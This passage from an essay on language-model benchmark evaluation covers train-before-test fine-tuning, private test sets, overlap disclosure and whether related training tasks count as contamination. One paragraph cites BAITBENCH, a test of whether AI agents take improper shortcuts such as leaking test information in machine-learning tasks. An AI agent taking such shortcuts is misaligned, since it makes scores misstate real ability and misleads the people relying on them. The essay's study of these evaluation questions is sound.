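Evaluators can also cancel an advantage by giving it to every model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed fine-tuning all the models in a comparison on the same task-relevant data before testing them. They tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and described each model's accuracy $A$ with the formula

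$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to beat random guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

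They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing it on GSM8K. The lead became small and statistically insignificant on both. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

Two further experiments suggest that practice at the task caused the original lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data, and the copies gained a similar lead over the originals. That lead disappeared once both groups had received the extra training. They also tested all the models on ARC and HellaSwag in two formats. Newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but they had a large one when it listed the same answers as multiple-choice options. Memorizing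 the questions should have helped them in both formats.

Giving every model the same training before a test also makes different tests rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests. The average rank agreement between two tests, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the average chance that two tests put a random pair of models in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, ranks models after this kind of fine-tuning.

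The procedure may also improve developers' incentives. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game in which developers choose how much effort to spend on raising their scores. They prove that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. If all models receive equal training before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

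Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models to apply this method. Many tests come without training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The results can also depend on which data is used for fine-tuning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

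Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs no training set. The model first practices on a single example with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Published fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model outscored the base model by an average of 27 points before this training and by almost nothing after it. A version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so the method does not erase every difference. It only works when answers can be counted as the same, which rules out open-ended tasks such as writing poems.

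If the gap disappears after equal training, the fine-tuned models may never have been better at mathematics, as Wang and Heckel suggest for many of them, or the base models may have quickly learned what the others had already learned. A user who wants a chatbot that works today still has reason to prefer one that is already trained. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this and recommend using equal training to measure a model's potential, alongside ordinary tests.

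If evaluators further fine-tuned a self-aligned chatbot such as Dromedary-2 and its rivals on the same OpenAssistant prompts and answers, they would partly overwrite the differences between training methods that they were trying to measure. It makes more sense to train the same base model with each method on one prompt pool, much as Dubois and colleagues did in AlpacaFarm. Any advantage from the source should then be similar for all the methods. The developer has to rerun the rival methods instead of copying their published scores, and a method that writes its own prompts from seeds would still have a different pool.

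### New and private prompts

New prompts prevent copying if they are written after the model's training data is complete. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, recall that GPT-4 solved all ten older Codeforces programming problems in a set and none of the more recent ones. They also point out that later models will train on data that includes the new prompts, so the test needs regular additions, which cost money and make it hard to compare scores from year to year.

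New test prompts can still come from the same source as a model's training prompts. If OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote 188 new questions, a model trained on their old ones would keep whatever advantage it had. Chatbot Arena receives new prompts every day, but from the same kind of visitors, some of whom repeat old questions. To deal with a shared source, a test's makers have to recruit different people to write the prompts, and they need to know whose prompts the models trained on.

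New prompts also don't stop developers from choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes companies that tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Singh and colleagues simulated this tactic and found that a weaker model family could overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer used it.

Keeping a test's prompts secret makes it harder to train on them or on similar prompts, but the public then has to trust whoever runs the test. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, object that some of the companies running private tests also sell training data to the developers they rank. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it evaluated their models. Such a company might favor its clients deliberately, or by accident if its training data and its test contain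 similar prompts or the same annotators work on both.

Bansal and Maini simulated the effect of shared annotators with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each answered the same 10,000 Alpaca instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to AlpacaEval's 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained copy 39.1% of the time.

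The training prompts were identical, so this gap of nearly 12 points comes from who wrote the answers and who judged them. This effect should matter less for self-aligned chatbots, which write most of their own answers. Human annotators' preferences may also be less consistent than a language model's. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in Scale AI's current rankings, but they recommend that test companies declare their financial ties to developers. A company could also disclose where it recruits its prompt writers without revealing the prompts.

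### What developers disclose

Readers can correct for a shared source only if they know about it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. They found that nine developers gave enough information to judge how much of the test data was in the training data. Four of these had released their training data, and five had published overlap figures and described their method. The other 21 in the paper's table did not give enough information, although the paper's text puts this number at 23. After contacting developers, the researchers obtained new information about three more models.

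The count is now more than two years old, and its standard was easy to meet. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues gave each model a 1 or a 0 without grading the quality of the overlap analysis, and they asked only about instance-level overlap. A developer could receive a 1 for reporting that no test question appears in the training data, without mentioning that both came from the same volunteers. The four models with open training data are the exception, because outsiders can trace the sources themselves.

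Two papers from October 2026 each disclose half of what a reader needs to know about overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It uses exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a check of meaning, which cover copies and close rewordings. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to judge if evidence is sufficient, includes no such search, but it states that its 1,063 training prompts come from the same families of tasks as the test and that only five test items are known to be separate. This disclosure is only a few sentences long, but it is more useful than the first for judging a shared source.

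For a chatbot tested on AlpacaEval, a full disclosure would give the name, version and file of each prompt collection used in the seed data, the reward model's training data and the chatbot's training data. It would also give the chatbot's win rate on each of AlpacaEval's five sources. All of this would fit in one table. A company that keeps its training data secret could publish only the win rates, but readers would not know which ones to discount.

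### Whether relatedness counts as contamination

Researchers disagree about whether a developer has anything to correct when no test question is in the training data. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, a November 2026 paper on how to mix training tasks, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues argue that related tasks are "expected" in general-purpose instruction tuning. Their own training pool includes AQuA and StrategyQA, which exercise the multi-step reasoning that the BBH test requires. They point out that this does not mean the model has seen any BBH questions or answers, which is the only situation they call leakage.

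Chanda and colleagues support the distinction with a search of about 6.07 million examples from 309 tasks, which found no exact duplicates of questions from any of their six tests. Runs of 13 shared tokens appeared in fewer than 1% of the questions on five tests, but in 20.8% of those on MATH-hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The researchers note that standard mathematical phrasing can produce such matches and that someone would need to examine them, so the search does not establish how contaminated MATH-hard is.

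Their results also give some support to the view that relatedness is not decisive. One rival method, LESS, picks training examples whose effect on the model resembles that of examples from the test, and trains a separate model for each test. Chanda and colleagues chose a single mixture without looking at any test, and it beat LESS in all 36 comparisons. If similarity to the test mattered most, LESS should have won at least some of them, unless it measures similarity poorly.

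Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that training on related tasks is "not a malpractice", but say it still distorts comparisons. A 19-point lead on GSM8K that disappears after equal training on related tasks is misleading whether or not anyone cheated. A search for copies cannot reveal such a lead, as the IFEval-style prompts in Tülu 3 showed. Chanda and colleagues drew 18 of their tasks from Tülu 3 and also tested on IFEval. If those tasks include the IFEval-style prompts, a mixture that sampled more of these prompts could score highest on IFEval, and their search would still find almost nothing.

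Training data can also be made to resemble a benchmark deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the examples, so hardly any would count as copies. This is a legitimate way to build a better model, but a rival model trained on data that was not selected this way would be at a disadvantage on those benchmarks.

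Some researchers count a shared source as leakage in its own right. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists placing samples from the same source in both the training and test sets as one of three ways test information reaches a model. It cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found this to be among the most common kinds of leakage in the fields they examined. In medicine, for example, a program trained on one scan of a patient may recognize the same patient in the test, and its score will then overstate how well it performs on new patients.

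This reasoning applies to chatbots if the score is supposed to describe people in general. Each OpenAssistant volunteer is then like a patient, and the developer should keep everything that one person wrote on the same side of the split. OpenAssistant's training and validation files don't meet that standard.
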